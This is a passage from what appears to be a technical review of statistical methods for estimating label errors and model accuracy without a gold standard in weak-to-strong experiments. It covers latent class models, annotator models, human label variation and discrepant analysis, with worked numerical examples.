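In the earlier constructed example, the supervisor, student and reference labels have true accuracies of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. With independent errors, the student repeats 15% of the supervisor's mistakes, because it is wrong on 15% of all items. Now suppose that it repeats 35% of them and makes fewer mistakes elsewhere, so that its accuracy is still 0.85. Both models are then wrong on 8.75% of items instead of 3.75%, and their agreement rises from 0.675 to 0.775. The errors in the reference labels are still independent of both models' errors, so each model's agreement with the labels stays the same.

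For the student, the calculation becomes

b² = 0.55 × 0.63 / 0.45 = 0.77

which gives b = 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.94. The same steps for the other two sources complete the last column.

| Source | True accuracy | Score against the reference | Latent class estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 0.75 | 0.725 | 0.81 |
| Student | 0.85 | 0.815 | 0.94 |
| Reference | 0.95 | 1 by definition | 0.86 |

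The student appears to be eight points more accurate than the reference labels when it is actually ten points less accurate. The accuracy estimates for the student and the reference labels have the largest errors. The reference labels were not involved in the copying, but their estimate is wrong because the model counts their disagreements with the two linked sources as mistakes in the reference labels.

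Ordinary scoring is closer to the truth than the latent class estimates for all three sources, and it is not affected when students copy their supervisor's mistakes. Comparing two training methods by their latent class estimates would tend to favour the one whose students copied more of those mistakes.

### Covariance terms

One remedy is to add a quantity to the model for each pair of sources that may share errors. Let *c* be the covariance of two sources among truly positive items. The probabilities of their possible labels on such an item are then

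both positive: Se₁Se₂ + c

only source 1 positive: Se₁(1 − Se₂) − c

only source 2 positive: (1 − Se₁)Se₂ − c

both negative: (1 − Se₁)(1 − Se₂) + c

A positive c makes the sources agree more often without changing the sensitivity of either. Truly negative items have their own covariance. In the symmetric example, where both classes have the same c, the agreement formula becomes

2 × agreement − 1 = b₁b₂ + 4c

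With c = 0.05 for the student and the supervisor, the true accuracies give 0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55, which matches the observed agreement.

This value of c corresponds to a correlation of 0.32 between the two models' errors, which is not extreme. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe, 2021) reports correlations between two tests for toxoplasmosis in pigs of 0.33 among infected animals and 0.49 among uninfected ones.

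The three sources provide only three agreement rates, but there are now four unknowns, including c. Setting c to zero gives the wrong estimates in the table, and setting it to 0.067 gives perfect reference labels and a student accuracy of 0.815. If the two classes are equally common, these solutions and the true one predict the same frequency for every pattern of labels, so more data would not help to choose between them.

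Schoneberg and colleagues tried to get around this with an algorithm that holds the covariances fixed while it estimates the accuracies, then uses the accuracies to update the covariances, and repeats. They tested it on simulated data from 10,000 animals. In one scenario, two weak tests shared many errors and a third, more accurate test was independent. Assuming independence gave errors of up to 20 percentage points. The algorithm came within 8 points when it started from roughly correct values, but gave wrong answers when it started from poor ones. All the solutions for a given scenario fitted the data equally well, so the starting values determined which one the algorithm reached.

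With the ceiling as a fourth source, the basic model has six more equations than unknowns, but a covariance for each of the six pairs in each class would add twelve unknowns. Researchers would have to assume that some pairs share no errors, and no pair in the table is an obvious candidate.

### Random effects for difficulty

When errors coincide because some items are harder than others, a single extra quantity per item can account for the pattern. Keddie and colleagues write a source's sensitivity on item *i* as

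σ(α + βsᵢ)

where σ is the S-shaped function used earlier. The quantity sᵢ, called a random effect, comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In a test of AI models, a high value would mean an easy item. The source's sensitivity on an average item is σ(α), and β measures how strongly the source responds to difficulty. For example, if σ(α) is 0.65 and β is 1, the sensitivity lies between 0.48 and 0.78 for the middle half of items. Specificity has a similar formula.

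A single random effect adds far fewer unknowns than a covariance for every pair of sources, but it assumes that a common cause affects all the sources involved. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* that one random effect cannot describe two separate pairs of linked tests. A weak-to-strong experiment could easily have that structure if the student copies the supervisor's errors and the ceiling model copies the labellers' errors.

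### Sources with different origins

Adding a source that is unlikely to share the others' mistakes may be better. For arithmetic, this could be a program that calculates the answer. For science questions, it could be an expert with a textbook, or a model from another developer. A second model trained on the same reference labels would add less, since it could learn the same labelling errors.

If the constructed example also includes a ceiling with an accuracy of 0.90 and errors independent of all the others, the student's accuracy can be calculated from three different groups of three sources. The two groups that include the supervisor give 0.94, and the one without it gives the correct answer, 0.85. The disagreement is evidence that something is wrong, although choosing the majority result would give the wrong value. A researcher who suspects that the student copies the supervisor can include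 a covariance for the two, and the four sources are then enough to recover all the true accuracies.

Goel and colleagues' measure of similarity between models could help to find suitable sources, but it also relies on an answer key.

### Simulations of ignored dependence

Keddie and colleagues simulated five tests on 500 patients, half of them infected. Four tests resembled blood tests for antibodies and could share errors, while the fifth resembled a bacterial culture and was independent of the others. The researchers created 1,000 datasets for each of four patterns of shared errors and analyzed them with five models.

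When the blood tests shared errors among infected patients, the independence model's estimate was least accurate for the culture, just as it is for the reference labels in the constructed example. Its 95% intervals for the culture's specificity contained the true value in only 8% of datasets. A model with a random effect for infected patients raised this to 97%. Including that random effect when it was unnecessary reduced precision by at most 2%, so Keddie and colleagues recommend including it even when researchers are unsure whether the tests share errors.

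They also found that assuming independence was still much better than treating the culture as perfect. Treating it as perfect made the blood tests' specificity look 10 to 20 percentage points too low. But their simulated culture missed 35% of infections. In the constructed example, the reference labels are wrong on only 5% of items, and assuming independence does more harm than treating the labels as perfect. Which assumption does less harm depends on how accurate the reference is and how many errors the other sources share.

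In a larger study, *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) simulated four tests to see whether researchers can detect shared errors from the data. Only tests 1 and 2 shared errors, and only among patients with the disease. Okkaoglu and colleagues varied the sample size, the prevalence, the tests' accuracy and the strength of the link between their errors, giving 504 combinations with 1,000 datasets each, and fitted the independence model to every dataset.

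The model typically overestimated the sensitivity of the linked tests by 9 points, and in some datasets by 40. Its 95% intervals for those sensitivities contained the true value about 18% of the time overall, but about 5% of the time with 5,000 patients, because larger samples narrowed the intervals without moving them closer to the true values.

A common check compares the observed correlation between each pair of tests with the correlation that the fitted model predicts. It detected some misfit in 74% of datasets. But it flagged tests 1 and 2, the pair that shared errors, in only 12% of datasets, and tests 3 and 4 in 65%.

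In one simulated setting, all four tests had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, so any two would agree on 82% of patients if their errors were independent. Shared errors raised the agreement between tests 1 and 2 to 87%. When fitted to these results, the independence model overestimated the accuracy of those two tests and underestimated that of the others. It then predicted 86% agreement for tests 1 and 2, which was almost right, but only 79% for tests 3 and 4, which actually agreed on 82%. The misfit therefore appeared between tests 3 and 4, even though tests 1 and 2 were the pair with shared errors.

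The check did work in some settings where tests 3 and 4 were much more accurate than the linked pair. The ceiling and the reference labels are usually more accurate than the supervisor and the student, but they can also share errors with each other, for separate reasons, so the check may still fail.

### Different models, the same fit

Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that assuming the wrong form of dependence can bias the estimates and that, with few tests, the data may not be enough to identify the right one. Erosheva and Joutard, in *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard*, describe two main candidates. In the random-effects model, difficulty varies smoothly. In the finite mixture model, some cases are so clear that every test gets them right, and errors occur only among the rest. According to *Latent Class Analysis*,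 a review of research on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, the two are typically very hard to tell apart with ten or fewer tests.

This problem is especially troublesome in weak-to-strong experiments. In the constructed example, the ceiling might instead repeat half of the errors in the reference labels while the student still copies its supervisor. If there are no other shared errors and the two classes are equally common, the second column of figures then fits the data exactly as well as the true figures do.

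| | Truth | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's accuracy | 0.750 | 0.775 |
| Student's accuracy | 0.850 | 0.885 |
| Ceiling's accuracy | 0.900 | 0.864 |
| Reference labels' accuracy | 0.950 | 0.909 |
| PGR | 0.67 | 1.24 |

In the alternative column, the student copies less than it really does and the ceiling copies more. Both columns give the same frequency for all 16 patterns of labels. Even with unlimited test items and knowledge of which pairs share errors, a researcher could not tell from the labels whether the student had beaten its ceiling. Ordinary scoring would give a PGR of 0.51, which is also wrong but at least does not suggest super-recovery.

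Real data show a milder form of the same ambiguity. Keddie and colleagues reanalyzed five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, on 320 patients in Thailand. The estimated sensitivity of culture was 60% when the model allowed shared errors only among infected patients, 74% when it allowed them only among uninfected patients, and 67% when it allowed them in both groups. The last model predicted the data best, but the other two did almost as well.

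Defenders of latent class analysis reply that it is sometimes reasonable to assume errors are independent. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, a study of genetic tests, notes that researchers with more than three tests can add correlation terms and check whether the fit improves. It found no convincing evidence that the laboratory methods shared errors. That is plausible for separate methods, but a student model learns from its supervisor, and none of these methods had learned from another's results.

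Others reply that knowledge of how the tests work can make up for information missing from the data. Weak-to-strong researchers are well placed to use this approach because they know which model trained on which labels. In the 2026 study by Okkaoglu and colleagues, models that included the correct links generally had much less bias than the independence model. When the links were unknown, the researchers included every possible pair and used priors that pulled unnecessary terms towards zero. This worked reasonably well when errors were shared only among patients with the disease. When errors were shared both among patients with the disease and among those without it, 22% of the runs failed to converge, and about half failed at the largest sample size. However, knowing the links would not resolve the ambiguity in the table, because both columns have the same links.

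The most convincing reply is to obtain some true labels, as Albert and Dodd did in a follow-up paper. According to a summary from the US National Institutes of Health, they found that true results for even a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence. In the constructed example, a careful check of 300 random reference labels would find about 15 errors if the first column were correct and about 27 if the second were. That difference is usually large enough to show which column is correct.

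### Asking one model many times

Repeated answers from one model share errors too, which is why ten judgments from one AI judge were worth only one or two independent ones in the experiment by Zhang and Martinez. If two ratings of the same item by one judge have a correlation of ρ, then N ratings contain as much information as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. On the main set of questions, ρ ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Even at 0.50, an unlimited number of ratings would be worth only two independent ones.

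Ignoring the correlation between a judge's repeated ratings of the same answer makes the judge look too accurate. Suppose a judge accepts right answers 80% of the time. If its ratings were independent, it would usually accept a given right answer in seven to nine of ten attempts. Real judges tended to accept a given answer nearly every time or reject it nearly every time. In the standard latent class model, such consistency counts as accuracy. The model underestimated the sum of the judges' false acceptance and false rejection rates in all 42 settings, by a median of 0.31.

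Zhang and Martinez replaced it with a *beta-binomial* latent class model. Each item has its own probability of acceptance, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible distribution over values between 0 and 1. The average probability is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and ρ determines how much items vary around these averages. In this model, even an unreliable judge is likely to give an item ten identical ratings when ρ is high. Estimating ρ along with the error rates generally requires at least five ratings per item.

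On the main set of questions, the new model's 95% intervals for the rate of wrongly accepted answers contained the value based on human labels in 19 of 21 settings, compared with none for the standard model. But the intervals had an average width of 0.53, about half the possible range, so they gave only a rough estimate of the rate. In simulations with ρ at 0.75 or higher, the model still underestimated the total error rate by 0.10 to 0.20. It also accounts only for a judge's tendency to repeat itself, so it would not correct for a student that copies its supervisor.

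Zhang and Martinez then tested whether a few human labels, which they treated as true, would help. In three settings where the judges could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones, revealing the labels of 5% of the answers (five to seven) reduced the average error in the estimated share of right answers from 0.286 to 0.030. But the model got worse at identifying which of the other answers were right. Its area under the ROC curve fell from 0.65 to 0.52, where 0.50 is chance, and was only back to 0.65 when half of the answers had labels.

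The improvement in the estimated share is less impressive than it looks because the researchers chose the revealed items so that the share of right answers among them was close to the share in the whole sample. This nearly reveals the quantity being estimated. Six answers chosen at random would be much less informative. Still, a separate simulation with random selection and labels for 10% of the items showed the same general pattern. A few true labels improved estimates for the whole dataset but not the ranking of individual items when the judge already did better than chance.

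Labels on some items cannot add information about other items where the judge's ratings are uninformative. This suggests that, in a weak-to-strong experiment, checking a small sample of labels could improve the accuracy estimates, and therefore the PGR estimate, without showing which of the remaining reference labels are wrong.

### What the hidden class represents

As the earlier example of reply length showed, the hidden class could reflect either the true label or a mistake that all the sources have learned.

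In a final constructed example, the labellers follow a rule that gives the wrong answer on 10% of items, such as preferring any reply that cites a source, and the supervisor and student have learned the same rule. The supervisor, student and reference labels match the rule on 75%, 85% and 95% of items, and their departures from it are independent. They therefore agree with one another as often as in the original three-source example, so the latent class model gives the same accuracies of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.95. But these figures measure how often each source matches the rule. If the departures are equally common where the rule is right and where it is wrong, the true accuracies are 0.70, 0.78 and 0.86.

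No test of fit would detect this, because the sources' errors are independent given the rule's answer. More models trained on the same labels would only make the estimates of rule-following more precise. Adding one source that was always correct would not help either. It would match the rule on 90% of items, so the latent class model would estimate its accuracy at 0.90 and rank it below the reference labels. Several such sources would agree with one another more often than the model predicted, and that misfit could alert researchers to the problem.

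## Models of annotators, and items with no single right answer

A published dataset usually gives one reference label per item, even when several people labelled it. If three of five people accepted an answer, the recorded label is "correct", just as if all five had. The individual annotations show which items people disagreed on, and a statistician can use the patterns of disagreement to estimate how reliable each person is and which recorded labels are probably wrong. The annotations can also show that people interpreted a question differently, in which case there may be no wrong label.

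Often the extra annotations don't exist. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, report that a single person usually labels the vast majority of a dataset, often more than 90%, and that agreement is measured on a small overlap. High agreement on the overlap is weak evidence that the labels are right. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, point out that two annotators who make the same mistake also agree. If each is 80% accurate on a two-way task and their errors are independent, they agree on the wrong label for 4% of items.

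### A confusion matrix for each annotator

The standard annotator model comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* to estimate how often individual observers make mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the true entry. It is a latent class model with people in place of tests. It allows any number of categories, and not everyone has to label every item.

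Each annotator has a *confusion matrix*, a table with a row for each true label and a column for each label the annotator might give. Each entry is the probability that the annotator gives the column's label to an item whose true label is the row's. With two categories, the matrix contains only the annotator's sensitivity and specificity and their complements. With more than two, it can show a particular habit, such as marking neutral statements as contradictions.

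Expectation–maximization again fits the model, with confusion matrices in place of each test's sensitivity and specificity. It can start by treating the share of votes for each label as the probability that the label is true.

In a constructed example, three annotators judge whether an answer to a science question is correct. Half of all answers are correct, and the current estimates are:

| Annotator | Sensitivity | Specificity | Label for this item |
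|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | Incorrect |
| B | 0.70 | 0.60 | Correct |
| C | 0.65 | 0.60 | Correct |

A correct answer would get these three labels with probability 0.05 × 0.70 × 0.65 = 0.023. An incorrect answer would get them with probability 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.144. The probability that the answer is correct is therefore

0.023 / (0.023 + 0.144) = 0.14

A majority vote would record the answer as correct, but the model gives an 86% chance that it is incorrect.

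The next step updates the estimates of the annotators' accuracy. Suppose the other items add up to 50 expected correct answers and 50 expected incorrect ones, and B rejected 30 of the incorrect ones. The new item adds 0.86 expected incorrect answers. B accepted it, so B's specificity falls from 30/50 = 0.60 to 30/50.86 = 0.59. A's specificity rises from 0.900 to 0.902.

*Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) shows that this amounts to a weighted vote on the log-odds scale, where the log-odds of a probability *x* is ln(x/(1 − x)). An annotator's weight is the log-odds of their sensitivity plus the log-odds of their specificity. A's weight is 5.1, B's is 1.3 and C's is 1.0. Someone who accepts 90% of all answers without reading them has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.10, so their weight is exactly zero.

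How common each label is also matters. Passonneau and Carpenter give an example with three annotators in which the majority's label has only a 0.11 probability of being correct, partly because only 20% of items truly have that label. If both labels were equally common, the probability would be 0.34.

Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to crowd workers' labels for the meanings of words in sentences, with up to 25 workers per item. The labels cost less than half as much as those from trained annotators, and the model assigned most items a label with high certainty, even for words on which the trained annotators often disagreed. The model's estimate of certainty is too high, however, if the workers tend to make the same mistakes.

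### Difficult items and useful content

Dawid and Skene's model gives each annotator the same error rates on every item of a class. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added item difficulty. In their model, called GLAD, the probability that a labeller is right about a two-way item is

1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

where α is the labeller's expertise and β, which is always positive, is how easy the item is. On a very hard item β is near zero, and everyone's chance of being right is near one half. A negative α describes a labeller who tends to give the opposite of the right answer.

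To test whether difficulty matters, Whitehill and colleagues simulated 50 labellers and 1,000 images, half of them easy and half hard. Every labeller was right about the easy images. On the hard ones, good labellers were right 95% of the time and bad labellers 54%. GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, Dawid and Skene's model 8.4% and majority voting 11.2%. (The paper gives a ratio of 25 good labellers to one bad, but a majority of such labellers would almost never be wrong, so the ratio was probably the reverse.) A bad labeller is right 77% of the time overall, so Dawid and Skene's model gives that person's votes far too much weight on hard images, where they are little better than guesses.

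GLAD also outperformed majority voting on real photographs. Crowd workers sorted 160 pictures of smiles into genuine and social ones, and GLAD's labels agreed with those of certified experts on 78% of the pictures, compared with 72% for majority voting.

Raykar and colleagues instead added a classifier, which their method trains on the items' content while estimating the annotators' reliability. The classifier and the reliability estimates improve each other. The classifier's prediction for an item replaces the overall prevalence in the calculation above, so an item that resembles known tumours starts with a higher probability of being one. This helps when an item has few labels or only unreliable ones.

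The method was tested on breast images whose true labels came from biopsies. With five simulated radiologists, two good and three poor, the estimated labels had an area under the ROC curve of 0.991, compared with 0.962 for majority voting. But the simulated radiologists' errors fit the model's assumptions exactly. With four real radiologists and 75 lesions, the area was 0.944 for the estimated labels and 0.937 for majority voting. The gain was larger for the classifier trained in the process, from 0.828 to 0.879.

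Both methods still assume that an annotator is equally skilled on every subject. A later model, described in *Modeling Annotator Expertise*, allows an annotator to be reliable on one kind of item and unreliable on another.

### Scoring a student against probabilities

An annotator model gives every test item a probability μ that its true label is positive. Raykar and colleagues suggest using these probabilities directly to evaluate classifiers. A student that answers "positive" gets μ points for the item, and one that answers "negative" gets 1 − μ. The student's average score across items is its *expected accuracy*. On the item above, a student that rejected the answer would get 0.86 points, compared with 0 under a majority-vote key.

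Expected accuracy penalizes strong students for using information that the annotations lack. It is the right average only if the student's answer carries no information about the truth beyond what the annotations contain. Take a group of items on which the favoured label has a probability of 0.70. A student that is always right would choose the favoured label on 70% of them and the other label on 30%, for an expected accuracy of 0.70 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.58. A student that always repeats the favoured label would get 0.70.

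This can also distort PGR. In a constructed test of 1,000 items, 800 have certain labels and 200 are contested, with a favoured label that has a probability of 0.70. The supervisor, student and ceiling have true accuracies of 0.75, 0.90 and 0.95 on the certain items. On the contested items, their accuracies are 0.60, 0.65 and 0.85. Their errors are independent of the annotators' errors.

| Scored against | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
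|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.720 | 0.850 | 0.930 | 0.62 |
| Favoured labels | 0.708 | 0.832 | 0.888 | 0.69 |
| Label probabilities | 0.703 | 0.825 | 0.871 | 0.72 |

Half of the ceiling's lead over the student comes from the contested items, where both imperfect scores understate gains. Scoring against the favoured labels shrinks gains on those items to 2 × 0.70 − 1 = 0.4 of their true size. Scoring against the probabilities applies the factor of 0.4 twice, which shrinks the gains to 0.16 of their true size.

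If the independence assumption holds, researchers can undo this by scoring the models against the favoured labels and dividing the gains on each group of items by 2μ − 1, where μ is now the favoured label's probability. On the contested items, the student's gain of 4 becomes 10 and the ceiling's gain of 20 becomes 50, which restores the true PGR of 0.62. Researchers have to leave out items with μ near 0.50 or group them with others, because the division magnifies their noise.

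A confidence interval for PGR should include the uncertainty about the labels as well as the choice of items. One way is to add two steps to each round of the paired bootstrap. After drawing the test items, a researcher

1. draws plausible error rates for each annotator and recalculates the label probabilities;
2. draws a true label for each item from its probability, and scores all three models against the same drawn labels.

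Without drawing the labels, the interval would be too narrow, because a model is either right or wrong about a contested item and would instead get exactly 0.70 points every time. (With the corrected gains, the division replaces this step.) Drawing the error rates accounts for mistakes in estimating how accurate the annotators are. If the annotator model overestimates one person's accuracy, it distorts the probability of every item that person labelled.

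Raykar and colleagues offer what they call a crude approximation for the error rates. If an annotator accepted 35 of 50 expected positives, the sensitivity follows a beta distribution with parameters 36 and 16, so it plausibly lies between about 0.56 and 0.81. The approximation treats the expected counts as known, so the true uncertainty is larger.

### When the student helps to set the labels

A strong model may label items better than human annotators do, which is a reason to add it as another annotator. But if it is also the student, it helps produce the reference labels used to evaluate it.

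The effect can be large in the joint method of Raykar and colleagues. Suppose the student serves as the classifier in the three-annotator example and puts a 95% probability on the answer being correct. Replacing the prevalence of 0.50 with the student's 0.95 raises the label's probability, and so the student's score for the item, from 0.14 to 0.75, even though the only new evidence is the student's own opinion.

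The remedy is to refit the annotator model using only the labels from sources other than the student. Raykar and colleagues describe such a version, which needs no classifier. Aroyo and Welty similarly compare each crowd worker's answers with the summed answers of all the other workers.

A weak-to-strong experiment should exclude the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model from setting the answer key, along with closely related models such as other versions of the same pretrained model. Leaving out only the model being scored isn't enough. If the supervisor helps set the student's key, the student gets credit for mistakes it copied from the supervisor. And if each model has a different key, their accuracies can't be combined in the same formula.

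*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that AI judges favoured their own answers, whether or not they had a grading rubric. Eight models from four developers ranked answers to 620 questions from clinicians. The study compared the rank each answer received from the model that wrote it with its average rank from the other models. The paper recommends using panels of judges from different model families.

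A judge's preference for its own answers is hard to measure, because a good model may be right that its answer is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) notes that a judge compared with a much weaker rival could correctly prefer its own answer every time. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts separate reference judgments from the judge's scores. These reference judgments must come from a source that does not share the judge's errors.

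Using a related model is much less harmful when it affects only the training labels. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to check steps of biological reasoning, using labels from several weaker sources merged by majority vote. One source was Qwen3-4B, the same pretrained model that became the student, but the final test compared answers with separate biological data. Training on the merged labels gave an average F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) of 68.5%, compared with 66.9% for a single source.

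### Disagreement as information

Every model so far assumes that each item has one true label. If six annotators read a sentence one way and four read it another way, Dawid and Skene's model treats the six as correct and lowers its estimate of the other four's accuracy, even if both readings are reasonable.

Aroyo and Welty argue that it is a mistake to assume most questions of meaning have a single right answer. They asked people which medical relation a sentence expresses. Everyone agreed about a sentence that calls antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. People disagreed about one that says that when antibiotics were in short supply, people used DDT to control the insects that carry typhus. The second sentence implies that antibiotics treat the disease, but does not state it. The level of agreement reflects how clearly each sentence expresses the relation, and a single label would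 hide that difference.

Medical experts agreed on only 30% of the sentences, and they tended to mark relations they knew to be true even when the sentence did not express them. Detailed instructions can raise agreement, but Aroyo and Welty say this can force people to give answers they don't believe. For example, one set of guidelines told annotators to treat geographic relations as static, so a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting away from the capital counted as placing her there.

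In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) separates errors, such as slips of attention, from plausible variation, where people give their best judgment but differ because the item is ambiguous or the question is subjective. One of her examples is whether a comment is toxic. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026), who reviewed research on annotation from 2020 to 2025, go further and call it a fallacy to treat disagreement as technical noise.

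The best evidence comes from the VariErr dataset, whose annotators had a chance to change their minds. Four annotators labeled 500 pairs of statements by whether one statement follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, and explained each label. Two months later, they judged all the labels and explanations without knowing who had written them. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that they approved a typical label about 90% of the time, even though they had often chosen different labels at first.

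Chew and colleagues also compared two definitions of error. Compared with other items, ambiguous items had nine times the odds that a label differed from the consensus, but about a third lower odds that annotators later rejected their own label. If slips caused most of the disagreement, annotators should have rejected more of their own labels on ambiguous items.

Chew and colleagues derived their measure of ambiguity from the annotations, which may account for part of both results. They also found that some items were hard for everyone, and they acknowledge that two annotators may agree consistently because they share a bad shortcut. An annotator who stands by an answer may still be wrong, since someone with a misconception would do the same. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) similarly criticizes earlier work for overlooking that label variation contains both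 noise and signal.

### Scores that keep the disagreement

If people's answers differ for good reasons, a student could try to predict the whole distribution of answers. One simple measure of its error is the Manhattan distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares. If 70% of people prefer reply A to reply B, a student that predicts 70% for A has a distance of 0. A student that is certain of A has a distance of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, which is worse than the 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 for one that predicts an even split, even though A is the more popular reply.

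Some researchers also test whether a model can predict which items people will disagree on. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) explains why this test cannot replace measuring the distance between the predicted and actual distributions of answers. A model that predicts 80% of people will say yes when only 20% do gets the amount of disagreement right but the majority answer wrong.

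Another option is to predict the answers of particular people. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that used both kinds of score on four datasets with published individual annotations. The last two columns give the error in predicting particular annotators' answers (0 is perfect) for a baseline that always gives the most frequent label and for the best system.

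| Task | Items | Annotations | Annotators | Baseline | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating sarcasm | 7,036 | 31,984 | 872 | 0.239 | 0.156 |
| Detecting irony | 18,778 | 94,342 | 506 | 0.316 | 0.289 |
| Rating paraphrases | 500 | 2,000 | 4 | 0.362 | 0.080 |
| Inference (VariErr) | 500 | 1,933 | 4 | 0.345 | 0.124 |

Annotators can disagree widely. The four annotators rated, on a scale from −5 to 5, whether "Have you seen an alien craft?" means the same as "Have you ever seen an alien?", and they answered −3, −1, 4 and 5.

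Systems predicted individual annotators' answers well only in the two datasets with four annotators. In those datasets, they could also read the annotators' written explanations, which can give the answer away. On irony, the best system barely beat the baseline. All the annotators in the tests also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not show whether a system could predict a new person's answers.

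The distributions are uncertain when few people label each item. If 70% of a population would give one answer and five people label the item, the observed shares differ from the true ones by an average Manhattan distance of 0.35, so even a perfect prediction would appear that far off on average. On irony, with about five annotators per item, the best system's average distance was 0.42 and the baseline's was 0.52. Aroyo and Welty needed about 15 workers per sentence before the distribution settled. Language models cannot yet fully replace additional annotators. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites a finding that distributions of model annotations only partially match human disagreement.

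Researchers can also narrow the question until it has an answer. They can ask which reply a specific group, such as practising nurses, would prefer, or which reply contains fewer factual errors. Some people will still object to such a rubric, as the Lewinsky example shows, but it makes clear whose standard the score uses.

### Verdicts, ceilings and super-recovery

People who oversee an AI system have to make decisions, such as whether to approve a piece of code, and a reward model has to score one reply above another. Predicting that 30% of reviewers would object is not enough to decide whether to go ahead.

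A stated rule for turning a distribution of judgments into a verdict can reconcile the two positions. For example, a developer might follow the majority on tone but block any reply that at least a fifth of reviewers consider dangerous. Once the population and the rule are fixed, there is a correct verdict, and a label can be wrong about it. If 70% of people prefer reply A and the rule is to follow the majority, a label from one randomly chosen person will be wrong 30% of the time.

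When people prefer different replies, a model's score has a ceiling even if no label is a mistake. If every pair of replies splits people 70 to 30 and the test records one person's choice per pair, a model that always predicts the majority's choice scores about 0.70, and no model can reliably do better without knowing who the labeller was. The 72.6% agreement rate among preference labellers, mentioned earlier, could equally mean that each labeller identifies the better reply 84% of the time or that 84% of people really prefer the same reply. One label per pair is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

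A student that outscores its ceiling on such data has predicted people's choices better but does not necessarily have better judgment. The result can also depend on whose choices are used as the reference labels. In a constructed example, a student matches doctors' preferences on 80% of items and the ceiling matches them on 75%, so the student shows super-recovery. On patients' preferences, the student matches 70% and the ceiling 78%, so the student falls short.

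The choice of score can matter just as much. When recovery is calculated from distances instead of accuracies, it is the supervisor's distance minus the student's, divided by the supervisor's distance minus the ceiling's. Suppose again that every item splits people 70 to 30, and that the supervisor's average distance is 0.50 and the ceiling's is 0.20. A student that always picks the majority's answer with complete certainty has the highest possible accuracy, but its distance is 0.60, so its recovery is (0.50 − 0.60)/(0.50 − 0.20) = −0.33.

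None of the four datasets in the competition contains moral judgments or preferences between AI replies. To use these scores on the ChatGPT comparisons, where the original students recovered least, researchers would first need several people's answers to each comparison.

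## Checking labels by hand, and correcting scores from the check

Latent class and annotator models infer errors from patterns of disagreement, and both can give badly wrong estimates when sources share mistakes. A more direct method is *adjudication*, in which someone judges an item again more carefully to decide its true label. This takes time, so researchers usually adjudicate only part of a test set. Their choice of items can bias the result as much as the original label errors did.

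### Rechecking only the apparent mistakes

Checking only the items where the student contradicts the reference label, and correcting the label wherever the student is right, can only raise the student's score, because each correction turns an apparent mistake into a correct answer. The student also keeps undeserved points where it repeated a label error, because those items are never checked. The ceiling loses a point on every corrected item where it had given the old answer.

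Medical researchers call this practice *discrepant analysis*. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an example in which the same 220 patients take a new test and an older, imperfect one.

| New test | Old test | Patients | With the disease | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 |
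| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 |

The two tests agree on 211 patients, or 95.9%. A perfect third test, given only to the nine patients on whom they disagree, confirms the new test's result in eight. If researchers correct the other test's results for those eight patients, agreement rises to 99.5%, and the new test appears to detect 45 of 46 cases. It actually detects 44 of 51, or 86.3%. The correction overlooks six patients whose disease both tests missed, because the third test was used only where the two tests disagreed.

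The new test is correct for 212 patients, or 96.4%, so the original agreement was much closer to the test's accuracy than the "corrected" figure was. The FDA points out that even settling disagreements by coin toss would raise the apparent agreement. Here, tossing a coin for each of the nine disagreements would raise it to 98.0% on average.

The practice became controversial in the 1990s over tests for chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection. The established method, cell culture, missed some infections that new tests found by copying the bacteria's DNA until there was enough to detect. These infections counted as false alarms when the new tests were compared with culture, so researchers used discrepant analysis to credit the new tests with them. Hadgu (1996), in *The Discrepancy in Discrepant Analysis*, objected that the resulting estimates of sensitivity and specificity were too high,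 even with a perfect third test, and that nobody should evaluate a test this way.

Defenders of discrepant analysis replied that treating culture results as correct was worse. *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates* (1998) found that discrepant analysis biased specificity only slightly, and generally less than culture did. For sensitivity, the result depended critically on whether culture ever gave false positives.

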